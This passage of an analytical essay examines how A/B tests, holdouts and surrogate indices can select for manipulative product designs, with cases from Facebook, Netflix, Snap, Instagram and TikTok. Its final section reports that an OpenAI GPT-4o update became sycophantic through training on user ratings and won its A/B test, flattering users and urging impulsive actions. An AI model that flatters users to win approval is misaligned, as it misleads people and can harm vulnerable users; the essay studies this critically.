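Nearly all of these holdouts measure how much people use a product. Facebook's holdout from ads is a rare case in which researchers asked what a product was worth to its users. Since 2013 Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of its users. It assigns them when they open an account, and they don't know they are in the group. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 13,449 of these people and 39,717 other users in 13 countries. Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta at the time.

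The researchers made each person one offer of money to stop using Facebook for a month. In the United States, the offer was one of nine amounts between $5 and $100, chosen at random. People had a reason to answer honestly because Facebook told them it might carry out their choice, and it did so for a random few. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to estimate the price at which half of users would agree.

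That price was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −$3.06 to $1.25, so ads seem to have little or no effect on what Facebook is worth to a typical user. But people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so a team that measured welfare by time spent would have concluded that ads clearly harm users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may draw people's attention to other sites, and they cite earlier work in which time spent and value were only weakly related.

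Users vary widely around the medians. Slides on the study by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that 19% of users would leave for a month for less than $5, while 24% would want more than $100. The study compared only the normal number of ads with almost none, so its results don't show what doubling the ads would do. Participants were also asked to leave while their friends stayed, which may raise the payment they want.

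As in the browser-extension study, the price doesn't separate enjoyment from habit. Measures of use are worse at telling the two apart, and a simple model shows why.

### Why coming back doesn't prove that people are glad they came

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan imagine a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only what they do. Its users are like a party guest who eats a whole bowl of chips but would have preferred the host to take it away. A host who judged what the guest wanted only by what the guest ate would refill the bowl.

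In the model, a person looks at one item after another and has two selves. The deliberate self, which they call system 2, gets an average value $v$ from each item and gives up $W$, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item it wants to continue with probability $q$. The impulsive self, system 1, is drawn to the next item with probability $p$, and then the person continues without thinking. Once the deliberate self has had enough, it gains nothing more, but the person stays until the impulse lapses. The expected net value of a session to the deliberate self is

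$$E[S] = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p}$$

and the expected number of items is

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

as long as the net value isn't negative. If it would be, the person doesn't open the app at all. The first term in each formula covers the time the person wanted to spend, and the second covers the time they couldn't tear themselves away.

With $v = 3$ and $W = 1$, the formulas give:

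| Design | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds the deliberate self's interest longer | 0.71 | 0 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Appeals more to impulse | 0.50 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Appeals to impulse as much as users will bear | 0.50 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

The second and third designs both lengthen sessions by 75%, so an A/B test on session length can't distinguish them, even though one nearly doubles the value of a session and the other cuts it by more than a third. The last row shows the point that maximizes engagement when only $p$ can change. Every test up to that point would have shown an improvement, but the user gets no net value there, and any further increase in $p$ makes them quit abruptly.

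Retention should be a better measure than session length, because in this model the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing the two: long sessions combined with a falling number of users are a sign of compulsion. But the fall can come late. Suppose that people differ in what else they could be doing, with $W$ spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. A person opens the app as long as

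$$W \le \frac{v}{(1-q)\,E[T]}$$

For the third design, the limit is $6/3.5 = 1.71$, so everyone keeps coming. A retention holdout would show no effect, although the average value of a session has dropped from 4 to 2.5. If $p$ rises to 0.7, the limit falls to 1.38 and about 12% of people leave. We can tell from retention whether a product is still better than nothing for its users, but we can learn little about how much better it is.

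It is also optimistic to assume that the deliberate self controls every visit. A notification or a habit of reaching for the phone can lead someone to open the app before they have considered whether they want to. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about posts embedded in other sites, which reach people who never decided to visit. When impulse drives both the visit and the session, retention can rise even though the net value to the user is negative.

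A longer holdout doesn't solve this, because it measures more visits but not what they were worth to users. It may even favor compulsive designs. In the earlier example, the habit-forming version's weekly gain had to exceed 18% of the initial loss to win a twelve-week test. Over 52 weeks, it has to exceed only about 4%, if the habit keeps growing at the same pace. Clickbait lost Facebook's two-year test because it eventually made people less active, but a design that people regret using and still keep using would pass.

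A company needs other evidence to tell the two apart. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay. In the table, users of the second design would answer 3.5 items, the number they looked at, while users of the third would answer 2. Another test is to insert a break into the feed. People who leave as soon as it appears were probably staying on impulse. Neither measure is a safe target by itself. A platform could eliminate unwanted use by driving everyone away. Some content that appeals to impulse is also worth more to the deliberate self, so the best design for users may still leave them with a little regret.

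## How do surrogate indices predict long-term effects, and when do they mislead?

Companies can't wait a year for a holdout result before every launch, so many estimate the long-run effect of a change from what users do in the first week or two. Some use a proxy metric, a single short-term measurement thought to predict the long-term outcome. Others build a surrogate index, which combines several short-term metrics into one prediction of that outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) worked out in *The Surrogate Index* when such a prediction is correct.

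### From early behavior to predicted retention

The method needs two sets of data. In the new test, the company knows which version each user got ($W$) and the user's short-term metrics ($S$), but not yet the long-term outcome ($Y$). For a set of past users it knows $S$ and $Y$, although none of them saw the new version. With $P=E$ marking the new experiment and $P=O$ the older observational data, the steps are:

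1. In the past data, fit a model of the long-term outcome given the short-term metrics, $\mu(s) = E[Y \mid S=s, P=O]$.
2. Use the model to predict the outcome of every user in the new test.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

Suppose that in past data, 60-day retention rises by 5 points for each active day in a user's first week and by 1 point for each friend added. If a new design adds 0.1 active days and 0.2 friends, the index predicts that retention will rise by $5 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.2 = 0.7$ points. Any linear index multiplies each short-term treatment effect by a coefficient from the past data and adds the results.

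The answer is correct under three assumptions, where $X$ stands for anything known about users before the test:

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | $W \perp (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) \mid X, P=E$ | Among similar users, chance decides who gets which version |
| Surrogacy | $W \perp Y \mid S, X, P=E$ | Once we know a user's short-term metrics, the version they got says nothing more about their long-term outcome |
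| Comparability | $P \perp Y \mid S, X$ | The same short-term metrics predict the same long-term outcome in the past data and in the new test |

Leaving out $X$, the average long-term outcome under the new version is

$$E[Y(1) \mid E] = E[Y \mid W=1, E] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid S, W=1, E] \,\big|\, W=1, E\,\big] = E[\mu(S) \mid W=1, E]$$

Random assignment justifies the first step. The second step only groups users by their short-term metrics. In the third step, surrogacy lets us drop $W=1$ from the inner average, and comparability lets us replace data from the new test with past data, which turns that average into $\mu(S)$. The same steps work for the control group, so the difference in average predictions equals the long-term treatment effect.

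A/B tests satisfy unconfoundedness by design. The other two assumptions are much harder to defend, and the company cannot check them with these data because neither dataset records both the version a user saw and their long-term outcome. For example, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) studied price discounts, where surrogacy means that a discount affects later retention only through things like early spending and how much content people consume.

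If the assumptions hold, the index gives a more precise estimate of the long-term effect than the real outcome does, because it leaves out the variation in retention that early behavior doesn't predict. Athey and colleagues tested this on a California job-training program. Using six quarters of data, they could estimate its effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the real outcome. But Sigerson and colleagues collected the views of experts, who warn that these narrow confidence intervals don't account for uncertainty about the assumptions.

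Another difficulty is that product changes usually stay in place. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, point out that the standard index estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that stops when the test ends. A launched change keeps acting on users, so part of its effect never passes through their behavior in the first weeks. The paper's method predicts each period's metrics from the previous period's. In two experiments on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, each with over a million users, it reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasts.

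### What Netflix found in 200 tests

Netflix tested a surrogate index when it compared decisions at two weeks and two months. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, studied 1,098 versions of personalization algorithms. The long-term outcome was the average of a daily metric over 63 days, and the index was a weighted sum of the same metric's values on the first 14 days. This is a form of autosurrogate, which uses the short-run effect on a metric to estimate the long-run effect on that same metric.

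Decisions based on the index matched about 95% of the two-month decisions. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also won at two months (its precision), and these made up 65% of all the versions that won at two months (its recall).

About 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant. If half of the rest were wins, then roughly 100 of every 1,000 versions won. A team following the index would have launched 65 of those winners, missed the other 35, and launched about 17 versions that didn't win. The index would therefore have disagreed with the two-month results on 52 versions and agreed on about 95%. But a rule of never launching anything would have agreed 90% of the time, so precision and recall are more informative than the 95% figure. More reassuringly, a team following the index would never have launched a version that proved significantly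 harmful at two months.

Two months of data are noisy too, so some of the 17 extra launches may have been real improvements. Some of the agreement also comes from overlapping data, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average.

Missing a third of the winners may be acceptable if shorter tests let a company run more of them. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 53% more tests would make up for the missed winners, while cutting tests from two months to two weeks allows up to four times as many. Four times as many tests at 65% recall would find 2.6 times as many winners, if the extra ideas were as good as the old ones.

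Experts told Sigerson and colleagues that more elaborate indices rarely do much better than an autosurrogate. One reason is that effects rarely change sign, so the early effect usually leads to the right decision. An autosurrogate also doesn't require a theory of why people come back, since anything that has already changed their visits shows up in it. Managers also want to know why a metric moved, which is hard to explain when the metric comes from a model with dozens of inputs.

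Autosurrogates do worse when the outcome has no good short-term version. A two-week test can't measure monthly active users, for example, and few people book a holiday in any given fortnight. Autosurrogates are also unreliable for new products, and for revenue when a company can earn more now by giving up engagement. They can't predict a reversal either. If a company only scales up the early effect, any design that looks good after two weeks will have a positive forecast.

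### Why more activity can predict retention without causing it

An index can predict the wrong sign for a long-term effect even when the test is perfectly randomized, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose half of an app's users have plenty of free time. They open the app on 6 days of their first week, and 70% are still users after 60 days. The other half are busy, so they open it on 2 days, and 50% stay. In the past data, 4 more active days go with 20 percentage points more retention, or 5 points per day, although the visits themselves don't make anyone stay.

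Now the company tests a notification that adds 0.4 active days for everyone. The index predicts a retention gain of $5 \times 0.4 = 2$ points. The true effect is zero, because a notification doesn't give anyone more free time. If it also annoys one user in a hundred into leaving, the true effect is −1 point, but the company launches it because the index predicts a gain.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) describes confounding on streaming services, where free time raises both viewing and the chance that someone keeps their subscription. This violates surrogacy because, among people who were active on five days, those who got a notification tend to be busier than those who came without one, and so are less likely to stay.

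The paradox can occur even if activity causes retention and the change affects retention only through activity, as Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) note in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*. Suppose 80% of users are loyal and will stay regardless, while each active day adds 10 points of retention for the other 20%. A redesign adds 0.6 active days for the loyal users and removes 0.4 for the others. Average activity rises by $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.4$ days, so the index again predicts a gain of 2 points. But retention falls by $0.2 \times 10 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ points.

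Athey and colleagues derive the size of the error when surrogacy fails but the other assumptions hold:

$$\tau - \tau_{\text{index}} = E\left[\big(\mu_1(S) - \mu_0(S)\big)\,\frac{p(S)\,(1-p(S))}{p\,(1-p)}\right]$$

Here $\mu_1(s)$ and $\mu_0(s)$ are the expected long-term outcomes of treated and control users with the same short-term metrics $s$, $p(s)$ is the share of users with those metrics who got the new version, and $p$ is the share of all users in the test who got it. The fraction is small if you can tell from the metrics which version someone got. In a typical A/B test you almost can't, because the effects are tiny. The fraction is then close to 1, and nearly all of the difference $\mu_1(s) - \mu_0(s)$ becomes forecast error. In the notification example, that difference is about −2 points.

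Measuring more short-term outcomes can make a surrogate index more accurate. Athey and colleagues imagine an index that predicts purchases from clicks on ads, fitted on ads that gave useful information. The index overrates a clickbait ad, which gets many clicks from people who don't want the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's site would reduce the error, because people who feel tricked tend to leave quickly. The larger index would still overrate a clickbait ad that leads to an absorbing but useless page.

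### Metric gaming and Goodhart's law

In these examples a harmful design happens to score well, but a team can also aim for the score. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave an example of this metric gaming. Engagement on day 7 may have correlated with engagement on day 60 in past experiments, so a team can send people a notification every 7 days. More of them then open the app on day 7, but they come because of the notification, so their visits no longer predict later engagement as they used to.

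Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. For a surrogate index, comparability breaks down because the link between day 7 and day 60 came from users who returned on their own, while the team has filled the day-7 group with people who didn't return on their own.

If a team tries notifications after 3, 5, 7 and 9 days and launches the one with the highest predicted retention, the tests will favor day 7 because the index gives that day extra weight. This can happen without anyone planning it, and the team may sincerely believe it has found the moment when people most welcome a reminder.

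### Learning the index from past experiments

The paradox arises because the index was fitted to differences between users instead of the effects of changes. Sigerson and colleagues report that long experiments have exposed this weakness. At Pandora, researchers compared the results of the 21-month test of ad load with estimates from observational data. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign, even though the researchers tried detailed controls, repeated observations of the same people and other standard corrections.

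A biased index can still lead to good decisions if it ranks changes in roughly the right order. Two organizations at the workshop reported that their observational indices closely matched long-term results. But companies run so few long experiments that such checks would often miss a serious failure.

The workshop's experts prefer to learn the index from past experiments that measured both short-term and long-term effects. Each experiment is one data point, and the slope of a line through the points shows how much retention changes when a design adds an active day. Because random assignment caused the extra activity, free time should no longer distort the slope.

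Chance differences between groups can make the estimated effects on two metrics correlated across experiments. In some experiments, the treatment group happens to contain more people with free time, who are more active and also stay longer, so the estimated effects on activity and retention are both too high. Sigerson and colleagues describe a way to see this correlated measurement error. If a company shuffles the group labels of its old experiments, every true effect is zero, yet the estimated effects on any two related metrics are still correlated.

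Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that the covariance of the estimated effects equals the covariance of the true effects plus that of the noise. For one short-term metric, it follows that

$$\text{estimated slope} \approx h^2 \beta + (1 - h^2)\, b$$

where $\beta$ is the true slope across experiments and $b$ is the misleading slope across users. As in the breeder's equation, $h^2$ is the share of the variance in the estimated short-term effects that reflects real differences between changes. Suppose the designs a company has tested lose 1 point of retention for each active day they add, while the slope across users is +5. With $h^2 = 0.5$, the estimate is $0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 5 = +2$, which has the wrong sign.

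Adding more experiments of the same size doesn't help, since they all have the same bias. With ten times as many users in each, $h^2$ would rise to 0.91 and the estimate would fall to about −0.45. Few companies can run experiments that large, so researchers have looked for ways to reduce the bias with fewer users.

A company can split each experiment's users at random into two halves. Both halves have the same true effects but independent noise, so the company can compare the short-term effect in one half with the long-term effect in the other. Bibaut and colleagues refine this with the jackknife, which compares each user with an average over everyone else in the experiment. The remaining bias shrinks as the total number of users across all experiments grows, so a large archive of small tests becomes useful. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues,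 2023) instead fits a statistical model that separates true effects from noise, and applies it to 307 A/B tests of a recommender. Sigerson and colleagues report that Day and colleagues (2026) use past experiments at Meta in a similar way to train a model that predicts long-run changes.

These corrections remove the noise but still require an assumption about effects that bypass the short-term metric. The model of Bibaut and colleagues allows such effects but assumes they are unrelated to the effects on the metric. Pushy designs could easily violate this assumption, because the notification that brings back the most people this week may also annoy the most people.

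A simpler approach is to look for past experiments that resemble the new one. *Many Hands Make Light Work* does this with 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. It takes a new test's daily effects from days 6 to 19, finds past tests whose effects followed a similar path, and uses them to predict the effect on day 55. The paper also tests the standard assumptions. Surrogacy and comparability together imply that, in a linear model, treatment effects develop over time the same way as ordinary outcomes. A statistical test clearly rejected this ($p = 0.00002$).

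The new method made smaller errors than versions of the surrogate index that use only group averages. The researchers had no data on individual users, so they couldn't compare it with the standard index. Matching also works only if the archive contains something similar. A new way of pressuring users may produce the same curve in its first three weeks as a real improvement, and the method would then match it with real improvements.

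Even large companies often have too few past long experiments to learn an index from experiments alone, which takes at least as many as the index has inputs. Sigerson and colleagues add that the experiments must be of the same kind, since an index learned from experiments on notifications can be badly wrong about experiments on ranking.

### When to trust a proxy

A proxy must be closely related to the north-star metric and easy to measure precisely, and these two qualities tend to conflict. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more sensitive a proxy was in the short term, the less it detected long-term movements in the north star. Tripuraneni and colleagues combine the two in one measure of quality:

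$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{corr}(\tau_Y, \tau_S)}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_e^2/\sigma_{\tau_S}^2}}$$

The numerator is the correlation between true effects on the north star metric and true effects on the proxy. The denominator grows as the noise in the test increases relative to the spread of the proxy's true effects.

Suppose effects on clicks have a correlation of 0.5 with effects on retention and a noise ratio $\sigma_e^2/\sigma_{\tau_S}^2$ of 0.1, while effects on active days have a correlation of 0.9 but a noise ratio of 9. Clicks score 0.48 and active days 0.28, so clicks are the better proxy. With twenty times as many users, the noise ratios fall to 0.005 and 0.45, and the scores rise to 0.50 for clicks and 0.75 for active days, so active days are the better proxy. The best proxy depends on the size of the test, and a company with small tests has a good statistical reason to select for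 clicks.

A test often measures the north star as well, but imprecisely. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou 2026) derives how much weight to put on the north star and how much on a proxy. Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests, with "plays" as the north star and clicks as the proxy. About 60% of the versions had a significant effect on clicks, but only 25% had one on plays. In tests with fewer than about 2 million users per group, the best rule ignored plays. It put 52% of the weight on clicks at the median size of 5 million, and about 10% at 25 million.

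Launching on clicks alone still brought higher expected gains in plays than launching on plays alone, at every test size in the data. But in Chou's simulations, the chance of launching a change that did nothing for the north star rose as tests got larger. A large test can detect even a tiny gain in clicks, including one that doesn't help the north star. If half of the useless changes raise clicks slightly, a company that launches on clicks will launch nearly all of that half once its tests are large enough.

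### What an index does to the outer loop

A surrogate index can lead a team to favor slow effects on users without running a long test. In the earlier example, the habit-forming version of an app failed a two-week test but won a twelve-week one. An index fitted to past experiments might predict the later gain from the effect's improvement of 0.1 a week, so the team could approve the version after two weeks. Teams that run only short tests would then also have an incentive to build habit-forming products.

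Optimizing for long-term effects can also protect users. Google's model of ad blindness predicted lasting effects from short tests in much the same way, and Google later showed fewer ads. The benefit depends on whether the index correctly predicts how people will respond.

When a surrogate index is imperfect, launching the changes with the highest predicted effects favors designs that the index overrates. Suppose each predicted effect is the sum of the true effect on retention, the index's error for that design, and measurement noise. Suppose also that these three parts are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05%. If a company runs 1,000 tests and launches every change whose predicted effect exceeds 0.098%, as in the breeding example, it launches about 129 changes. Their average predicted gain is 0.141%, of which a third is the true effect,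 a third is measurement noise, and a third is the index's error. Larger tests would reduce the noise but not the index's error, which comes from the designs themselves.

Because of this gap, the launch process can keep selecting for a manipulative trait that doesn't improve retention or benefit the company. If the trait has a correlation of 0.2 with the gap and none with the true effect, each launch adds 0.19 standard deviations of the trait, or about 24 over the 129 launches, compared with a typical drift of 11. That is about as much as in the breeding example, where the trait did raise the metric.

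Only long-run results can reveal the gap, so Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. A company can refit its index whenever such results arrive, but they take months, and in the meantime it keeps launching the changes that the old index overrates.

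## Has selection by experiment produced manipulative products?

The arithmetic of selection shows that experiments could make a product more manipulative. To show that they did so in a particular case, we need evidence that the company tested a change on users, that the change won on a business metric, that the company launched it because it won, and that it influenced people in a way that they would reject or that harmed them. We need all four because a company can use a fake discount that it never tested, or launch a harmless new shade of blue because it won a test.

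Five cases come with enough evidence to grade:

| Case | Tested? | Won on a metric? | Launched because it won? | Rejected by users, or harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake countdown timers in online shops | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, they deceive people |
| Twitter's feed ranked by engagement | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only in part |
| Snapchat's return to notifications at night | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to plaintiffs | Probably for some users |
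| Instagram's visible like counts | Yes, by hiding them | Yes, hiding them lost | Kept for that reason, according to plaintiffs | Some measured harm |
| ChatGPT's update of April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes, though lasting harm is unclear |

The ChatGPT update is the strongest case because the company itself has explained why it launched.

### Fake countdowns and other dark patterns

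A dark pattern is an interface that benefits a service by leading people into choices they might not otherwise make. The online shop JustFab, for example, showed a countdown timer for an offer that remained valid after the timer ran out. Researchers have found deceptive timers on 140 shopping websites, and dark patterns of some kind on more than 1,200.

These designs combine old retail tricks with psychological research on how to nudge people and with growth hacking, the use of programming, design and marketing to gain users quickly. Designers used A/B testing to settle details that psychology had left open. A designer may know that people follow a crowd, but not which message about other customers will sell the most hotel rooms. A fake timer is meant to make shoppers hurry without making them panic, but no theory gives the right length, so a shop can try 5, 15 and 30 minutes and keep whichever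 sells the most.

A team can also create a dark pattern without intending to. If it tests several sizes for the "Sponsored" label on search ads, the smallest may get the most clicks, partly from people who didn't notice the label. Google once changed its labels in a way that made ads hard to tell from ordinary results. Clicks on ads presumably rose, but Google withdrew the design after a public backlash.

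The evidence of deception here is much stronger than the evidence of selection. The 140 websites with timers didn't necessarily each test them, because some companies sell ready-made dark patterns that a shop can install with a few lines of code. Shops can also copy a design from each other, even if only the first shop to use it tested it, or if none did.

Tracking consent notices provide better evidence of what users would reject. When a notice asks people to opt in, well under 1% give informed consent, and nearly all such notices use designs that push people to agree. But outsiders can see only the finished notices, not any experiments that may have shaped them.

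### Did Twitter's users want what the ranking showed them?

Twitter's long-running chronological holdout showed that people saw far more posts a day with a ranked feed. In February 2023, researchers working without Twitter's cooperation examined whether people wanted those posts. They recruited 806 American users, who took part 1,730 times. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten posts from the user's ranked feed and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. The user then rated the posts in random order, reporting which emotions the author expressed, how the post made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it. Everyone rated both feeds, so differences between people can't explain the results.

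In the ranked feed, 62% of political posts expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The ranked posts also made people feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. People wanted the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, but across all posts they slightly preferred the ranked feed, by 0.06 standard deviations.

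Users would therefore reject some of what the ranking showed them, but not the ranking as a whole. We would expect the political result if posts that get replies also tend to be angrier.

The experiment compared two finished feeds, so its results can't show whether any particular launch caused the extra anger. It also measured feelings right after reading. Another experiment, on Facebook and Instagram, found that feed ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps after up to three months.

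Users' stated wishes are an imperfect standard too. When the researchers sorted each person's roughly 20 posts by what that person had said they wanted, anger and hostility both fell. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained.

### Test records from the lawsuits

American school districts have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube over designs that they say addict teenagers. Their main filing, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), quotes hundreds of internal documents, some of which report A/B tests. The districts' lawyers chose the quotations to convince a judge that the case should go to trial, and the public version blacks out many of the numbers.

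The companies asked the judge to rule for them without a trial, arguing in part that the districts had not separated the effects of design from other causes. Meta also says that any harm comes from what people post, not from the platforms. JURIST's *Meta disputes claims of deliberately addicting minors as landmark social media trial begins* (2026) reports Meta's denial at the start of a related federal trial, which includes claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey.

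Snap's test record is the simplest. Snapchat used to pause push notifications between midnight and 7 a.m. In an A/B test, removing this pause increased daily active users, though the public version redacts the amount. According to the districts' brief, Snap then dropped the pause because it impeded growth. If that account is right, the case meets the first three criteria.

The evidence for the fourth is indirect. Snap found in late 2023 that people who turned off all notifications did so mainly to focus on school, work or friends. Those users disliked interruptions, but others may have welcomed a message at 1 a.m. The finding also doesn't measure how much sleep anyone lost.

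Instagram's experiments with like counts provide better evidence of harm, because Meta measured users' feelings as well as their activity. In 2019 Meta announced a test, called Project Daisy internally, that hid the number of likes on posts. The brief quotes researchers who found that hiding the counts made users significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves. It also reduced how often teenagers and adults compared their likes with other people's. But it lowered advertising revenue by about 1% and time spent by 0.29%. Meta shelved the change after tests in early 2020 and brought it back in 2021 as an optional setting. From January 2023 to March 2025, only 3.48% of young users turned it on.

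Users can see like counts, so this case is weak on covertness, one of the four axes of manipulation, and stronger on harm. The quoted results concern how people compare themselves with others, which is narrower than general well-being. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saw some appeal in removing the counts but doubted that a full launch would be positive, so the metrics may not have been his only reason.

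Internal warnings also matter for judging intent. Researchers at Facebook wanted to find and change features that people struggled to control, such as video autoplay and endless scroll, according to a document quoted by Egypt Independent. A company that keeps such a feature after its own staff raise the problem comes close to the recklessness that Marcia Baron's definition of manipulation requires.

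### How tests protect existing designs

Facebook introduced the like button in 2009, a decade before Instagram tested hiding like counts. A feature can enter a product for any reason, but if people come to use the product more because of it, every later test of removing it will show a drop in use. Selection can therefore preserve a manipulative design even if no test led to its adoption.

Guardrail metrics can have a similar effect on safety features. Meta's Take a Break feature suggests that people stop after 20 minutes on the app. The brief quotes a plan to disregard any version that materially reduced growth, engagement or revenue. The team couldn't test switching the reminder on by default for new teenage users, because executives thought turning it off later would look bad. Meta launched it as an option, and 0.45% of users adopted it.

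Suppose the reminder cuts time by 10% for everyone who uses it. With 0.45% of users using it, total time falls by 0.045%. If Meta had switched it on for everyone and 40% had kept it, total time would have fallen by 4%. The effect on each person who uses the reminder is the same in both cases, but a guardrail that allows a loss of 0.1% would pass the version that hardly anyone uses and block the other.

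TikTok went further and set a limit on how much its screen-time tools could reduce use. According to a planning document quoted in the brief, the goal was to raise daily active users and retention by improving how people saw the app, not to reduce time spent. In tests, the tools did not shorten minors' sessions or lower retention. TikTok later gave American teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could bypass by typing a four-digit code. Douyin, the Chinese version from the same parent company, had already imposed a fixed limit of 40 minutes on verified users under 14.

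TikTok had a commercial reason to care about its reputation. In a 2021 document, its staff wrote that the biggest deterrent to using the app was the belief that it was addictive, and they called compulsive use "rampant," according to *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026), an index of court exhibits by the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group. If people avoid apps that seem addictive, a company can improve retention by making its app less addictive. It can also improve retention by only making the app look less addictive, which reduces viewing time less.

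### Side effects of ranking changes

Some Meta employees described a correlated side effect in much the same terms as the breeding model. The brief quotes an internal assessment that work on Facebook's feed had raised visits and engagement but had often increased the spread of "integrity problems," Meta's term for harmful or rule-breaking content. According to the assessment, these increases could compound over time. Another employee said the ranking algorithm was tuned in a "maximally empirical, principle-less way."

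Meta did have safety guardrails. According to technical documents in the brief, they allowed a ranking change to worsen a safety measure by up to 0.1% for users in general and 0.24% for teenagers. If 20 successive launches each used the full allowance, the measure would worsen by about 2% for users in general and almost 5% for teenagers.

The looser limit for teenagers, which the districts present as a shocking choice, may have a statistical explanation. Estimates for a small group are noisier, so a team that wants few false alarms needs a wider limit. Another document quoted in the brief puts teenagers at 18% of daily users. The standard error for 18% of the users in a test is $1/\sqrt{0.18} \approx 2.4$ times as large as for all users, and the limit for teenagers, 0.24%, is 2.4 times the general limit of 0.1%. If this is the reason, teenagers would have received less protection without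 anyone having to decide that they deserved less. A side effect of 0.2% would block a launch if it appeared among users in general but would pass unnoticed among teenagers.

### How a flattering ChatGPT won its test

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. One person asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

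Two detailed accounts explain how the update got through. The company published its own postmortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Together they give this sequence:

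1. Engineers trained many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes.
2. Tests of intelligence and safety reduced these to a handful.
3. OpenAI gave the finalists to small groups of users in an A/B test. A version called HH stood out. Four employees said that people liked its answers better and that more of them returned every day.
4. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and found that it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.
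5. OpenAI had to choose between the test results and the testers' impressions, and it launched HH.

OpenAI writes that it launched the model because users who had tried it responded positively, and that this was the wrong call. Companies rarely admit in public that they launched a harmful change because it won a test. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy but did not measure it in its launch process, so it had no figures to weigh against the positive results.

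The randomly chosen users in the A/B test liked HH, and the people who complained were a vocal minority. Both reactions may have been sincere, because flattery can please people in a single answer and annoy them once they recognize it. Screenshots shared online probably helped many users notice the flattery. An influence that works best when people don't notice it is covert in Carroll and colleagues' sense.

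It is harder to say how much harm HH did. OpenAI acknowledged that HH validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. But HH was available for only about four days, and these cases involved other versions too. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG, a version from March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic, but OpenAI kept GG because it was better at math, science and coding.

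A small test would probably have missed such crises even if someone had counted them. After a later model launched, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a test has 20,000 people in each group and a new version raises that rate by half. The count would rise from 14 people to 21, a difference of only 1.2 standard errors, which is too small to distinguish reliably from chance. If the same version raised the share of users who return daily from 50% to 52%, the difference would be four standard errors, which the team would recognize as a clear gain.

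### What training did and what the test did

HH became sycophantic in training, before any A/B test. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each response. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Employees similarly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

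The A/B test then selected among finished models. Suppose there were five finalists, and sycophancy and daily return had a correlation of 0.5 across them. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the finalist with the highest daily return would therefore yield a model about 0.58 standard deviations more sycophantic than the average finalist. That difference could be trivial or large, depending on how much the finalists' sycophancy varied after training.

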